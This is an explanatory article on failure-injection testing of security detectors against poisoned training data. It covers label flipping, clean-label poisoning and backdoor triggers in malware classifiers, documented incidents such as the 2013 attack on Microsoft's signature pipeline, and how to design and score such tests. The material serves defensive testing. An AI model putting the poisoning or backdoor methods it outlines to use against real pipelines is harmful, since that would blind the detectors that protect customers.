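# Testing security detectors for tolerance to poisoned data: failure injection, recovery time and adaptive attackers

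## What is data poisoning in a security pipeline?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning system learns from, so that the system later makes errors that help the attacker. In computer security, this system is often a detector, which is a trained model, or an agent built on one, that labels files, network traffic, messages or alerts as malicious or benign. Antivirus products, intrusion detection systems and spam filters all contain detectors. Their owners repeatedly retrain them on outside data, some of which comes from attackers.

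An owner can find out how much poisoned data a detector can tolerate by deliberately poisoning it under controlled conditions and observing what happens. Engineers call the general technique failure injection. The result means little unless the tester knows where an outsider could insert bad data, what that person would want to achieve, and which errors to count.

### The path of one file

A security pipeline collects security data, labels it, trains a detector on it, deploys the detector and feeds the detector's results back. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes the pipeline Microsoft ran at the time. Customers and other security companies supplied files and telemetry (the reports that installed products send back to their vendor). An automated system analysed each file, and a classifier combined the analysis with the file's reputation to decide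 whether it was malware and, if so, which family it belonged to. Another program then wrote a signature, a pattern that antivirus software uses to recognise a file, and a last stage checked new telemetry for false alarms. Many pipelines now retrain a statistical model instead of writing signatures, but the steps follow much the same order.

When someone uploads a program that no security company has seen before to VirusTotal, the service scans it with many antivirus engines and shares it with the industry. This stage is *collection*, and an outsider can submit almost anything. Uploaders don't have to give a name. The suspicious files that Microsoft traced came through Tor, a network that hides the sender. Because companies share samples with one another, one upload can end up in many collections.

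The next stage is *labelling*. Outsiders cannot enter labels in the vendor's database directly, but they can build a file so that the labelling tools misjudge it, or send false telemetry that gives it an undeserved reputation. Batchelder and Jia listed false telemetry as a risk, looked for it among the reports that reached Microsoft through Tor, and found none.

Next the file goes through an *acceptance gate*, a check that new data, a new rule or a new model must pass before anyone uses it. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) puts the gate before training. Three models, each examining a different aspect of the file, must agree before it joins the training set. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), drawing on Google's experience with Gmail, recommends a gate before release, where a new classifier must correctly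 classify a "golden dataset" of curated attacks and normal content. An outsider can't access either kind of gate directly, but can still influence a gate whose reference files came in through the same feed as everything else.

An attacker normally cannot reach *training* itself without breaking into the company or tampering with its software. The attacker relies instead on a file already accepted into the training data, because the training program adjusts the detector to fit that file and its label. After *deployment*, the detector processes live files, and an outsider can send it inputs and often see the verdicts. Those inputs affect training only when they come back as *feedback*, which includes telemetry from customers' machines, "spam" and "not spam" clicks (which anyone with an email account can make), analysts' corrections and the past cases that an agent keeps in memory.

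Poisoning changes the detector, which may then err on files the attacker never touched. It differs from evasion, in which the attacker changes a file after training so that the deployed detector misjudges it, but leaves the detector as it was. Nelson and colleagues drew this contrast for spam in 2008. The usual spammer rewrites a message to get it past the filter, whereas they interfered with the filter's training and could make it reject legitimate mail. They assumed that the adversary controls some of the user's training data, which they called the contamination assumption.

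When an automatic tool labels incoming files, evasion can cause poisoning, because a file that evades the tool enters the training set with the wrong label. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) represents this with τ, the share of evasive files that the labelling classifier gets wrong. At τ = 0, every evasive file is correctly labelled malicious, and training on these files amounts to adversarial training, a recognised way to harden a detector. At τ = 1, every evasive file is labelled benign, and the files poison the training set as much as they can.

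### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker controls

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A newer NIST draft with the same title (Hamin, 2026) organizes the field similarly.

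Two of the goals in the taxonomy apply to poisoning. An availability attack degrades the detector's overall performance until its owner can no longer use it. An integrity attack corrupts only the few verdicts that the attacker cares about. A security team would more likely describe these attacks by their symptoms than by their goals.

The most obvious effect of poisoning is that the detector learns to miss attacks. It may let through malware of all kinds or only a single family. Vassilev and colleagues give an example from industrial plants, where operators retrain detectors because sensor readings drift as the plant runs. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to treat a later attack as normal.

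Poisoned data can also cause false alarms. Nelson and colleagues did this with spam messages that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block good messages. If this happens often enough, people turn the filter off. Batchelder and Jia worried about a more targeted attack, in which a crafted file would lead an antivirus product to flag one chosen company's clean program.

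A backdoor is a learned flaw that makes a detector classify malware as benign when the input carries a particular feature, called the trigger. It is harder to notice because the detector behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. The attacker must influence both the training data and the later input, a combination that, according to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires.

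The same symptom can fall under different NIST categories. A flood of false alarms is an availability attack, while a false alarm aimed at one program violates integrity. It is therefore safer for a tester to record the specific error, such as a missed malware family or a wrongly flagged program, than the category.

The taxonomy also separates attackers by whether they control the labels. Label flipping gives training samples the wrong label, for example by marking malware as benign. It needs little knowledge of the detector, though Vassilev and colleagues caution that ruining a whole model this way may require poisoning a large share of the samples. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies samples but doesn't control their labels, which may be correct. The harm comes from the samples' content. For example, an attacker might submit harmless programs that all share an odd feature. The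 labelling tools correctly mark them benign, the detector learns to treat the feature as a sign of benign software, and malware with the same feature later gets through. The 2008 attack on spam filters was similar, since the poisoned messages really were spam.

Poisoned training data can do harm even when it is correctly labelled. Dolejš and colleagues found that their crafted malware did harm when the labelling step marked it benign, but that performance stayed stable when the labels were right. However, they built those files to look benign, not to plant a trigger, so the finding does not show that correctly labelled data is safe in general. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Severi and colleagues that planted clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers for Windows, PDF and Android files. Some of the standard methods for cleaning training data failed to stop these backdoors.

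The two kinds of attacker are also harder to separate in practice than in theory, because an attacker with no access to the labels can still choose them. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes small changes to a file's bytes that alter antivirus engines' verdicts but leave the features used by a learning-based detector largely the same. In a test that used 13 engines to simulate a labelling service, with 30 malicious and 30 benign files as targets, the method produced samples that flipped every antivirus-based label tested, in both directions.

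### Why security is a special case

Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is hard in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. That is reassuring for many systems, such as a model that sorts photographs of machine parts, because the company training it can take the photographs itself.

A malware detector has to learn from malware, which criminals write. Rejecting outside samples would keep out poisoned data, but it would also leave the detector without examples of the newest malware. The feed therefore stays open, and Dolejš and colleagues quote an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day. This exposure helps explain why the earliest known poisoning attacks targeted security tools, beginning in 2006 with a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

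Analysts cannot read half a million files a day, so other automated tools supply most of the labels. Vendors rescan files with each other's engines, weigh each other's verdicts and share their conclusions. Agreement between several engines can then look like independent confirmation when they may have copied the same mistake. A tester who treats a pipeline's labels as the truth carries any errors in them into the test.

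### What has happened in practice

*Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) describes the best-documented case, which is also one of the oldest. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a file utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Its investigation found that hundreds of clean files, crafted to contain fragments of Microsoft's and other companies' detection patterns, had entered its automated signature-writing system a day earlier. The system misclassified the files as disguised malware and wrote signatures that matched clean code. A partner company that had copied one of the signatures also raised the false alarm.

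Microsoft observed the files, the bad signatures and the false alarms, but could only guess what the sender wanted. Batchelder and Jia's slides list the "assumed goal" as a search for holes in the automation. The damaged component was a signature generator rather than a trained statistical model, which limits how far the case applies to such models. Still, an automatic process drew a general rule from files an outsider had written, and customers got false alarms as a result.

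Google's account of Gmail is also first-hand, but it does not say whether the attacks changed the filter's behavior. Bursztein reported that advanced spammer groups regularly mark huge amounts of spam as "not spam", and counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google observed the "not spam" reports and inferred that they were meant to skew the filter, an inference that is hard to dispute. Vassilev and colleagues, in their summary of attacks on Gmail, say that attackers sent millions of emails and so got other malicious mail past the filter undetected, which is more than Google's own account supports.

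The third case comes from *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family (ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment). Somebody had uploaded many variants to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. All the variants had the same compile time, and their code was between 74 and 98 percent similar. The researchers concluded that a code-rewriting tool had produced them from one original. Most would not run, yet several vendors classified them as part of the ransomware family.

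The account up to this point rests on observation and some sensible investigation. The entry then states that the variants poisoned the dataset from which models learn to recognise the family, but it gives no measurements of any model before or after, cites no references and doesn't identify who was responsible. The labels may not even have been wrong, since a broken copy of ransomware is arguably still ransomware. The case shows that an unknown person could fill a shared feed with junk and have vendors label it, but any damage to a detector is inferred.

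### Counting the errors

Recall and the false positive rate describe most of what a poisoned detector gets wrong. Recall is the share of malicious items the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign items it wrongly flags. The invented counts below compare two detectors on the same 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files. One detector comes from a clean control, an identical run of the pipeline without the injected poison.

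| | Clean control | Poisoned run |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 950 | 860 |
| Malicious files missed | 50 | 140 |
| Benign files wrongly flagged | 100 | 90 |
| Benign files passed | 9,900 | 9,910 |
| **Recall** | **95.0%** | **86.0%** |
| **False positive rate** | **1.0%** | **0.9%** |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, falls only from 98.6% to 97.9% while the number of missed attacks nearly triples, because benign files outnumber malicious ones. The example is plausible. The detector that Dolejš and colleagues built caught 94.7% of malware before poisoning and 86.0% in the worst of their poisoned runs.

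Poisoning tolerance is the ability to keep errors and recovery time within stated limits under a stated kind and amount of poison. A detector's owner might require that, with labels flipped on 3% of the training data, recall stays above 93%, the false positive rate stays below 2%, and any breach of those limits ends within two days. If the poisoned run in the table had used that amount of poison, the detector would have failed on recall. A claim of tolerance can be checked only if it states the kind of poison, the amount and the limits, because a detector might pass with 1% of labels flipped but fail with 3%, or pass with 3% but fail against a backdoor made from a handful of files.

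Ordinary quality control can miss poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues say that standard metrics usually reveal availability attacks, because the drop in performance is large. But those metrics won't reveal a backdoor if the test set doesn't contain its trigger. Any metric also depends on the quality of its test data, which may have come through the same channel as the poison. In 2013, two of the crafted files that Microsoft had been tracking turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, an independent laboratory that compares antivirus products. Andreas Marx investigated and found that the files had arrived through sample sharing. Vendors give samples to aggregators, who share them with testers, and the testers curate what they receive but ultimately trust the vendors.

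Two stray files do little harm to a test, but many wrong labels can reverse its result. Suppose the same fooled engines labelled both the training and test sets, so the 90 malicious files that only the poisoned detector misses are labelled "benign" in both. Only 910 files now count as malicious, and each detector catches 860 of them, so recall is 94.5% for both. The clean detector still correctly flags the 90 mislabelled files, but these count as false alarms. Its measured false positive rate is therefore 1.9%, against 0.9% for the poisoned detector. An acceptance gate based on these figures would release the poisoned detector. To measure tolerance, a tester has to know exactly which samples are poison and score the result on files whose labels came from a different source.

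## How is a failure-injection test designed?

Testers can be surest which training samples are poisoned when they insert the poison themselves. Computer engineers developed this method on hardware. In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) proposed injecting physical faults into the prototype of a fault-tolerant computer to test whether its fault-handling parts worked.

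Engineers learn more from injecting faults than from waiting for real ones. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) explains that crashes are destructive and that the error behind one may have lain hidden for a long time, which makes the cause hard to trace or recreate. One of the tools it reviews, built at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, put a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber and exposed one processor to heavy-ion radiation. The other processor served as a reference, and any difference between the two showed that the radiation had flipped bits. A poisoning test has the same basic layout, with a clean control in place of the reference processor.

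Hsueh and colleagues also noted that injection shows what happens once a fault is present, but not how often real faults will occur. The same limit applies to testing detectors. A tester can measure how a detector performs when 1% of its labels are wrong, but the test doesn't show how likely an attacker is to get that many wrong labels in.

Netflix extended failure injection from prototypes to a running service. Its program Chaos Monkey shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, which pushed engineers to write software that could survive the loss of one. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned this practice into a procedure. The engineer defines a "steady state", a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour, and predicts that it will hold in both a control group and an experimental group. The engineer then introduces a realistic fault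 into the experimental group and tries to disprove the prediction by finding a difference between the two groups.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes one such experiment. Netflix's bookmarks service records where a viewer stopped watching, and viewers should be able to start a video without it. Netflix's testing platform, ChAP, builds two small copies of the server cluster that calls the service. It sends a random 1% of users to each copy, makes every call to bookmarks fail in one copy, and compares how many videos start in each.

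The fault ends when ChAP stops failing the calls, but a detector trained on poisoned data stays changed even after the tester deletes every bad record. Much of the extra care in a poisoning test is needed because of this.

### One classifier, from hypothesis to stopping rule

Suppose a company retrains a malware classifier from scratch every Monday on its latest 500,000 labelled files. A partner company's feed supplies 100,000 of them, half malicious and half benign. The owner wants to know what wrong labels in that feed would do. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

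The first step is to define normal behaviour in numbers. *Fully Automating Chaos Engineering with Large Language Models* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri, 2025) describes a tool in which language models plan and run chaos experiments. It defines each steady state as a measured value with a threshold, which the healthy system must meet before any fault is injected. For the classifier under test, recall has ranged from 94.6% to 95.4% over the past ten weeks, and the false positive rate from 0.8% to 1.1%. The owner sets a minimum recall of 93% and a maximum false positive rate of 2%, both measured on files that neither the partner nor the company's usual labelling tools have labelled.

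Next, before the first run, the owner writes a hypothesis that the results could refute: *with up to 3% of the partner's labels flipped from malicious to benign, every retrained classifier keeps recall at or above 93% and the false positive rate at or below 2%.* A single run at 92.8% recall refutes it. "The classifier is robust to label noise" would be too vague, since no result would clearly contradict it.

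A hypothesis can also survive because the test set is too easy. A useful check is to train the detector once more with all of the partner's malware labelled benign, keeping this run out of the results. If recall still doesn't change, either the test set can't detect the damage or the other feeds supply much the same files. In both cases, a pass at 3% would be weak evidence that the detector tolerates poisoning.

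The *injection point* determines which part of the pipeline the test covers. Flipping labels before the acceptance gate tests the gate and the classifier together, while flipping them after the gate tests the classifier alone. The owner of this classifier injects before the gate and counts how many flipped files get through. If the gate stops 1,800 of 3,000, the classifier has tolerated 1,200 wrong labels, not 3,000.

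The *dose* is the amount of the fault that the tester injects, and it needs a denominator:

| Partner's labels flipped | Files flipped | Share of the partner's malware | Poisoning rate (share of all training data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 6% | 0.6% |

Reporting the last row as "3% poisoning" would overstate the poisoning rate by a factor of five. To test a requirement stated for 3% of the training data, like the one in the previous section, the tester would have to flip the labels of 15,000 files, or 15% of this partner's labels.

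*Timing* matters too, because 3,000 wrong labels in one delivery may trip an alarm that a few hundred a week would not. In this test, the owner flips all the labels before one Monday's training, and the next training uses the correct labels again. Flipping them gradually would be a separate test with its own hypothesis.

The owner runs each of the four doses with the same five random seeds, which makes twenty trainings. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, which here are the files the injector flips and the point where the training program starts. For each seed, the 1,000 files the injector flips at the second-lowest dose and the 3,000 at the highest both include the 100 it flips at the lowest, so a rise in errors comes from more poison and not from a different draw of files. Whether five seeds are enough depends on how much the results scatter, which the next section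 covers.

The five runs at 0% are the *clean controls*. The owner runs the injector for these too, so it copies the data, selects files and writes their original labels back. If a copying error damages the classifier, the damage will then appear in the controls. Last Monday's released classifier would be a worse comparison, though it would take less work, because it was trained on different files and never passed through the test equipment. For the same reason, Netflix built a new cluster for the control group as well, instead of using the existing servers.

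Finally, the owner sets the *stopping rule* in advance. If a clean control breaks the limits, the owner stops, because something other than the poison is wrong. If an injected record turns up anywhere outside the test copy, the owner stops everything and cleans up. Otherwise all twenty trainings run to the end. The owner doesn't quit after three good seeds or add more seeds after a bad one, since either would make the amount of evidence depend on the results.

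It is hard to set the threshold for stopping a test automatically. At Netflix, a single device that kept failing could push up the error count of its whole group, so Basiri and colleagues had to raise the threshold on error metrics substantially. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a rare brand of television can't play video at all but the total number of videos started hardly changes. Similarly, a classifier could stop detecting a rare malware family with little change in its overall detection rate, so it makes sense to monitor a few important families separately.

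### Faults a tester can inject

*Wrong labels* are the simplest fault to inject, because the files don't change. A tester still has to choose which way to flip the labels and how to spread the flips. Flipping malware to benign can mainly lower recall, while flipping benign files to malicious can mainly raise the false positive rate. If the 3,000 flips in the example were scattered at random, they would mislabel about 6% of each malware family in the partner's feed. If they were concentrated, they could mislabel every sample of a family with 3,000 files, and the classifier might stop detecting that family while overall recall stayed above 93%.

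*Duplicates* give some files too much weight in training. The flood of near-identical ransomware samples that McAfee's researchers noticed was roughly this fault. Repeating 10% of a dataset tilts the detector towards those files, but repeating 99% amounts to training on nearly everything twice, so more duplication isn't always worse. The tester has to separate training files from test files before making any copies. Otherwise, copies of the same file end up in both sets, and the detector scores well on files it has already seen.

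*Deletions* imitate a feed that fails or a filter that discards too much. Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson (2023), in *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework*, tried two kinds on analytical chemistry data. The first removed training records of every kind in steps of 10% until a tenth were left, and the second removed only one class of compound. They applied one fault at a time and, for the first kind, left the test data unchanged. In most of their experiments, models with more training data tolerated faults better. A security tester would use the second kind to test what happens when one partner stops sending, say, malicious Office documents.

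*Delayed or reordered records* leave the contents of the feed intact. With a delay of one week, Monday's classifier is trained without the newest malware. Reordering does not affect a detector that trains from scratch on shuffled files, but it can do harm if the pipeline keeps only the last verdict to arrive for each file, because an old "benign" verdict that arrives after its correction overwrites the correction.

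A *compromised feed* combines several faults in one source. The tester replaces the partner's deliveries with an altered copy in which labels, timing and volume can all be wrong at once. This tests whether the pipeline's sources are independent. If two other vendors copy the partner's verdicts, the tester should alter their feeds to match, because a gate that would stop an error from one source may let it through when three sources repeat it.

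To test a *trigger pattern*, the tester adds a harmless artificial marker to some training files, then runs the trained detector on the same malicious test files with and without the marker. If the detector misses only the marked versions, it has learned a backdoor. No real file should carry the marker, and the tester should delete the model afterwards because it contains a working backdoor.

Passing a test shows only that the system tolerates the fault the tester injected. Basiri and colleagues report that Netflix once tested the failure of a service by making it return errors, and the rest of the system coped. Netflix still had an incident when none of that service's machines appeared in its internal directory. The service was unavailable in both cases, but the testing tool could inject only one type of error at each point.

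### TF-DM and the British Columbia studies

The training-data faults that researchers have injected most systematically are wrong labels, duplicates and deletions. In 2021, Niranjhana Narayanan and Karthik Pattabiraman of the University of British Columbia published TensorFlow Data Mutator (TF-DM), a tool that injects these faults into the training data of programs written with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

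The tool takes a dataset of *d* labelled samples and a percentage, such as 30%. It then picks 30% of the samples uniformly at random. For mislabelling, it replaces their labels with wrong ones. For repetition, it appends copies of them, so the dataset grows to 1.3*d* samples. For removal, it deletes them, leaving 0.7*d*.

In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (2021), Chan, Narayanan and colleagues used TF-DM on three image datasets: handwritten digits, small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They trained seven neural networks on each dataset and also combined the seven into an ensemble that decides by vote. They used TF-DM to mislabel or remove 10% to 80% of the training data, or to repeat 10% to 50% of it. They evaluated each of the 308 resulting configurations 20 times, and the training took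 15.5 days.

They measured damage with the accuracy delta. Of the test inputs that the cleanly trained model classifies correctly, it is the share that the model trained on faulty data gets wrong:

accuracy delta = (inputs right in the clean model and wrong in the faulty one) ÷ (inputs right in the clean model)

In the previous section's table, the clean control caught 950 malicious files and the poisoned detector missed 90 of those, so the accuracy delta on malware would be 90 ÷ 950, or 9.5%. This measure separates damage from a model's ordinary weakness. But two clean trainings with different seeds also disagree about some inputs, so the delta is usually above zero even without a fault. A tester who uses it should first compute it between pairs of clean controls.

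At a dose of 30%, the percentages of test images classified correctly were:

| Fault in the training data | CIFAR-10, best single network | CIFAR-10, ensemble | Traffic signs, best single network | Traffic signs, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 90.3 | 94.7 | 92.4 |
| 30% repeated | 84.6 | 86.9 | 93.2 | 92.0 |
| 30% removed | 79.4 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 88.3 |
| 30% mislabelled | 72.7 | 79.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |

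The vote was slightly less accurate than the best single network on clean data, but more accurate when data was wrong or missing. Networks that were more accurate on clean data didn't reliably tolerate faults better, so an owner can't choose a tolerant detector by its clean-data accuracy. Which faults did more harm also depended on the dataset. Wrong labels did the most harm on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs, losing 30% of the images did more harm than mislabelling 30% of them. Owners therefore have good reason to run the test on their own data instead of relying on somebody else's tolerance figure.

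A follow-up looked at remedies. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2022), in *The Fault in Our Data Stars*, compared five techniques for coping with faulty training data. Slides by Pattabiraman name them:

- label correction, which tries to repair wrong labels
- knowledge distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs
- robust loss, a training objective that wrong labels disturb less
- label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty
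- ensembles

Ensembles did best across the configurations and label smoothing came second, though the benefit varied with the dataset, model and fault. The group later studied wrong annotations in object detection and faster ways of finding good ensembles, according to the project's web page, UBC's *Building Robust ML Systems against Training Data Faults*.

These studies are a good model for how to inject faults, but their figures are weak evidence about malware. They used images, and the lowest fault rate they tested, 10%, is more than sixteen times the highest poisoning rate in the malware example. The faults were also random, and Chan and colleagues call them fundamentally different from an attacker's carefully crafted inputs. A later section discusses how much passing a test with random faults shows about tolerance to deliberately designed poison.

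### Offline, shadow or live

Chaos engineers prefer to experiment on the live system. Basiri and colleagues argue for this even when a complete test copy exists, because synthetic users never behave quite like real ones. To limit the risk, ChAP runs experiments only on weekdays between nine and five, affects at most 5% of the traffic in any region, and runs no experiments while engineers are moving users away from a failing region. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a public statement of the method last revised in 2019, makes engineers responsible for minimizing the "blast radius", the harm an experiment can do to customers.

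*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 articles by practitioners and found a growing emphasis on controlled experiments and on limiting risk. Of those articles, 32 came from vendors' websites, so the sample may reflect what vendors can sell.

The case for injecting poisoned data into a live system is weak. Customers may lose their files if their malware detector is poisoned, whereas a viewer in a Netflix experiment may only have to find their place in a film again. Limiting the traffic in the experiment also helps less, because one poisoned model can serve every customer.

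An *offline copy* is a frozen snapshot of the pipeline's data and code on separate machines. The tester can rerun the same week twenty times with different seeds, which no live system allows, and can throw everything away afterwards. All twenty training runs in the example are offline. However, a snapshot can't reproduce a live system's reactions, since no new malware arrives, no analyst notices anything odd, and no verdicts come back as feedback.

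A *shadow pipeline* receives the same live data as the real one and trains its own detector, but nobody acts on its verdicts. It shows how the gate handles real volumes and late deliveries, and whether the alarms go off on an ordinary day. It misses some feedback because customers don't see its warnings and so can't complain about them. If it writes to the same reputation database as the real pipeline, the poison can also reach production. The malware company would repeat only the 1% dose in the shadow pipeline, and would add two conditions to its stopping rule. The test would also stop if the real classifier left its normal range, or if a real outbreak began and the staff were needed elsewhere.

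Some useful drills need no poisoned data, so they can run in live production. Netflix can't switch off a whole Amazon data-centre region, so its engineers act as if one had failed and redirect the users. A security team can similarly pretend the current detector is poisoned and practise restoring last week's version. The team can start with a small group of customers, as in canary releasing, which RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* recommends for testing new model versions.

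### Tagging the poison without giving it away

ChAP attaches a note to each affected request, and the note travels with the request between services so that the right calls fail. A poisoning test can't mark its injected records this way. If each record carried a field reading "test", the gate might reject it for that reason alone. Worse, the training program might treat the field as a feature of the file. The classifier would then learn to associate "test" with "benign", which would accidentally create a backdoor.

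The tag should therefore be kept in a separate ledger, on a system that neither the gate nor the training program can read. For each injected record, the ledger lists the record's identifier, the file's cryptographic hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents), the original label, the injected label, and the run. Only the injector writes to the ledger, and only the clean-up and scoring programs read it.

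Injected records can be identifiable even without a tag. They might all arrive at three in the morning, come from one new account, or sit at the end of the batch. Before the real runs, the tester can train a simple model to tell injected records from genuine ones using only such administrative details. If the model beats chance, the injector is leaving traces that a gate could detect. Real attackers leave traces too, and a gate may use those, but it shouldn't pass the test by relying on traces that only the test setup produces.

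Clean-up depends on the fault. If a label was flipped, the tester has to restore its old value, because deleting the file would turn a labelling fault into a removal fault. A duplicate has the same hash as the original, so the clean-up program has to delete it by record identifier, since deleting by hash would remove both. To undo a deletion, the tester needs a saved copy of the file. Files get new hashes when the pipeline unpacks or converts them, so the ledger has to record the new hash at each step.

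Discarding the whole environment is safer than picking out the bad records, and Netflix similarly tears down both clusters after each experiment. The malware company gives every run its own copy of the data, then deletes the copy, the trained classifier and any rules or cached results the run produced. Before the first run, it also cuts the connection it uses to share samples and verdicts with other vendors. In 2013, a partner of Microsoft copied a bad signature and raised the same false alarm, and a careless test could spread wrong labels the same way.

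The company then uses the ledger for a final check, searching its production databases and outgoing feeds for every record on the list. In this case the search has to match both the file and its wrong label, because the same files are legitimately in production with the right labels. Last, the company trains once more on clean data and confirms that recall and the false positive rate are back within the limits. The system built by Kikuta and colleagues also rechecks every steady state after the fault is gone. Recovery time is a separate measurement, covered in its own section.

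### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

A test on artificial faults is useful only if the detector reacts to them roughly as it would to real ones. Software testers have studied this question for decades in mutation testing, where a "mutant" is a program with a small deliberate fault. In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) derived mutations for neural networks from catalogues of faults that developers had run into. They built 24 of these mutations into a tool that applies them before training.

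Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested whether mutants, which are models with deliberately injected faults, behave like models with real faults. They gathered 86 reproducible faults from public collections, each with a corrected version, and made two kinds of mutant from every corrected version. For the first kind, they used DeepCrime to insert a fault into the data or the training program before training. For the second, they altered the trained network directly, for example by shuffling some of its weights. They trained each model five times and recorded, for every test input, how often the faulty model got it wrong when the correct model got it right.

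They then compared the two sets of frequencies using two measures, coupling strength and behavioural similarity. Let *m* be the frequency for the mutant and *r* the frequency for the real fault on the same input. Both measures add up the smaller of *m* and *r* over all inputs. Coupling strength divides that sum by the sum of *m*, which gives the share of the mutant's damage that the real fault also causes. Behavioural similarity divides it by the sum of the larger of *m* and *r*, so it also falls when the real fault does damage that the mutant doesn't.

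In an invented example with three test files, the mutant causes errors with frequencies 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and the real fault with frequencies 1.0, 0.2 and 0.8. The smaller values for each file add up to 1.2, the mutant's values to 1.6, and the larger values for each file to 2.4. Coupling strength is therefore 1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75, and similarity is 1.2 ÷ 2.4 = 0.5. The real fault reproduces most of the mutant's errors, but the mutant is little help in predicting the real fault's errors on the third file.

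Faults injected before training had the highest typical coupling for 56 of the 86 real faults (with ties counted in their favour) and the highest similarity for 64. They also take far more computation, because every mutant must be trained separately. Earlier work cited by Ahmed and colleagues puts the difference at roughly 60 to 150 times. A poisoning test still needs faults injected before training, because editing a finished model skips the gate, the labels and the training that are being tested.

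Nineteen of the 86 faults were in the training data, such as missing values, duplicates and inconsistent entries. The mutants imitated these less well than they imitated programming mistakes, with similarity below 0.4 for all 19. None of the 19 was an attack, and the study didn't cover security detectors, so how closely random label flips resemble deliberate poisoning is still unmeasured. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* and likewise found gaps between the faults that tools can simulate and the failures that AI systems suffer in practice.

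A tester can narrow the gap by using the pipeline's own history. Basiri and colleagues recommend looking at past outages when choosing what to inject, and Rahal and colleagues based their faults on known problems in their data instead of drawing them at random. The malware company could look up every verdict that the partner later corrected. If most corrections concerned installers and advertising software, a second series of runs should flip the labels of similar files at the same four doses. The owner can then see whether the five random seeds made the classifier look better than it is.

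## How is the damage from poisoned data measured?

The damage is the difference in performance between a group of detectors trained on clean data and a group trained on poisoned data. Several measures of performance are worth comparing, because one can improve while another worsens. A poisoned detector may miss far more malware while its overall accuracy rises, and a detector with a working backdoor may match a clean one on every ordinary test.

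### Recall and the threshold

Most detectors give each file a score and flag the file if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign files. Reports of recall should therefore include the false positive rate, and comparing two detectors' recall is fair only when both have the same false positive rate.

Dolejš and colleagues split a collection of malicious and benign Windows programs, using 40% to train the defender's detector, 20% as the incoming feed, 20% to train a filter for that feed, and 20% for the final evaluation. They altered malware by adding material from benign programs, either entries in the import table (the list of outside functions a program uses) or whole sections of the file. They then added the altered files to the training data with the label "benign", retrained the detector and evaluated it. Nearly all the rates they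 published are multiples of 1/2,500, which suggests they tested about 2,500 files of each class.

| Added to each altered file | Poisoning rate | Recall | False positive rate | Area under the ROC curve | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.9922 | 0.597 |
| 2 import entries | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.9918 | 0.794 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.9927 | 0.674 |
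| 2 import entries and 2 sections | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.9927 | 0.678 |
| 5 import entries and 5 sections | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.9924 | 0.701 |
| 8 import entries and 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.9922 | 0.700 |

With 2.85% poison, misses rose from about 53 to 140 per 1,000 malicious files. False alarms fell from 32 to 9 per 1,000 benign files, because the threshold rose from 0.597 to 0.794. A higher threshold makes even an undamaged detector miss more malicious files, so the poison may have weakened the model less than the rise in misses suggests.

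The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Even in the worst run, poisoning barely reduced the area, from 0.9922 to 0.9918. The clean detector misranked 78 of every 10,000 pairs of malicious and benign files, and the poisoned detector misranked 82.

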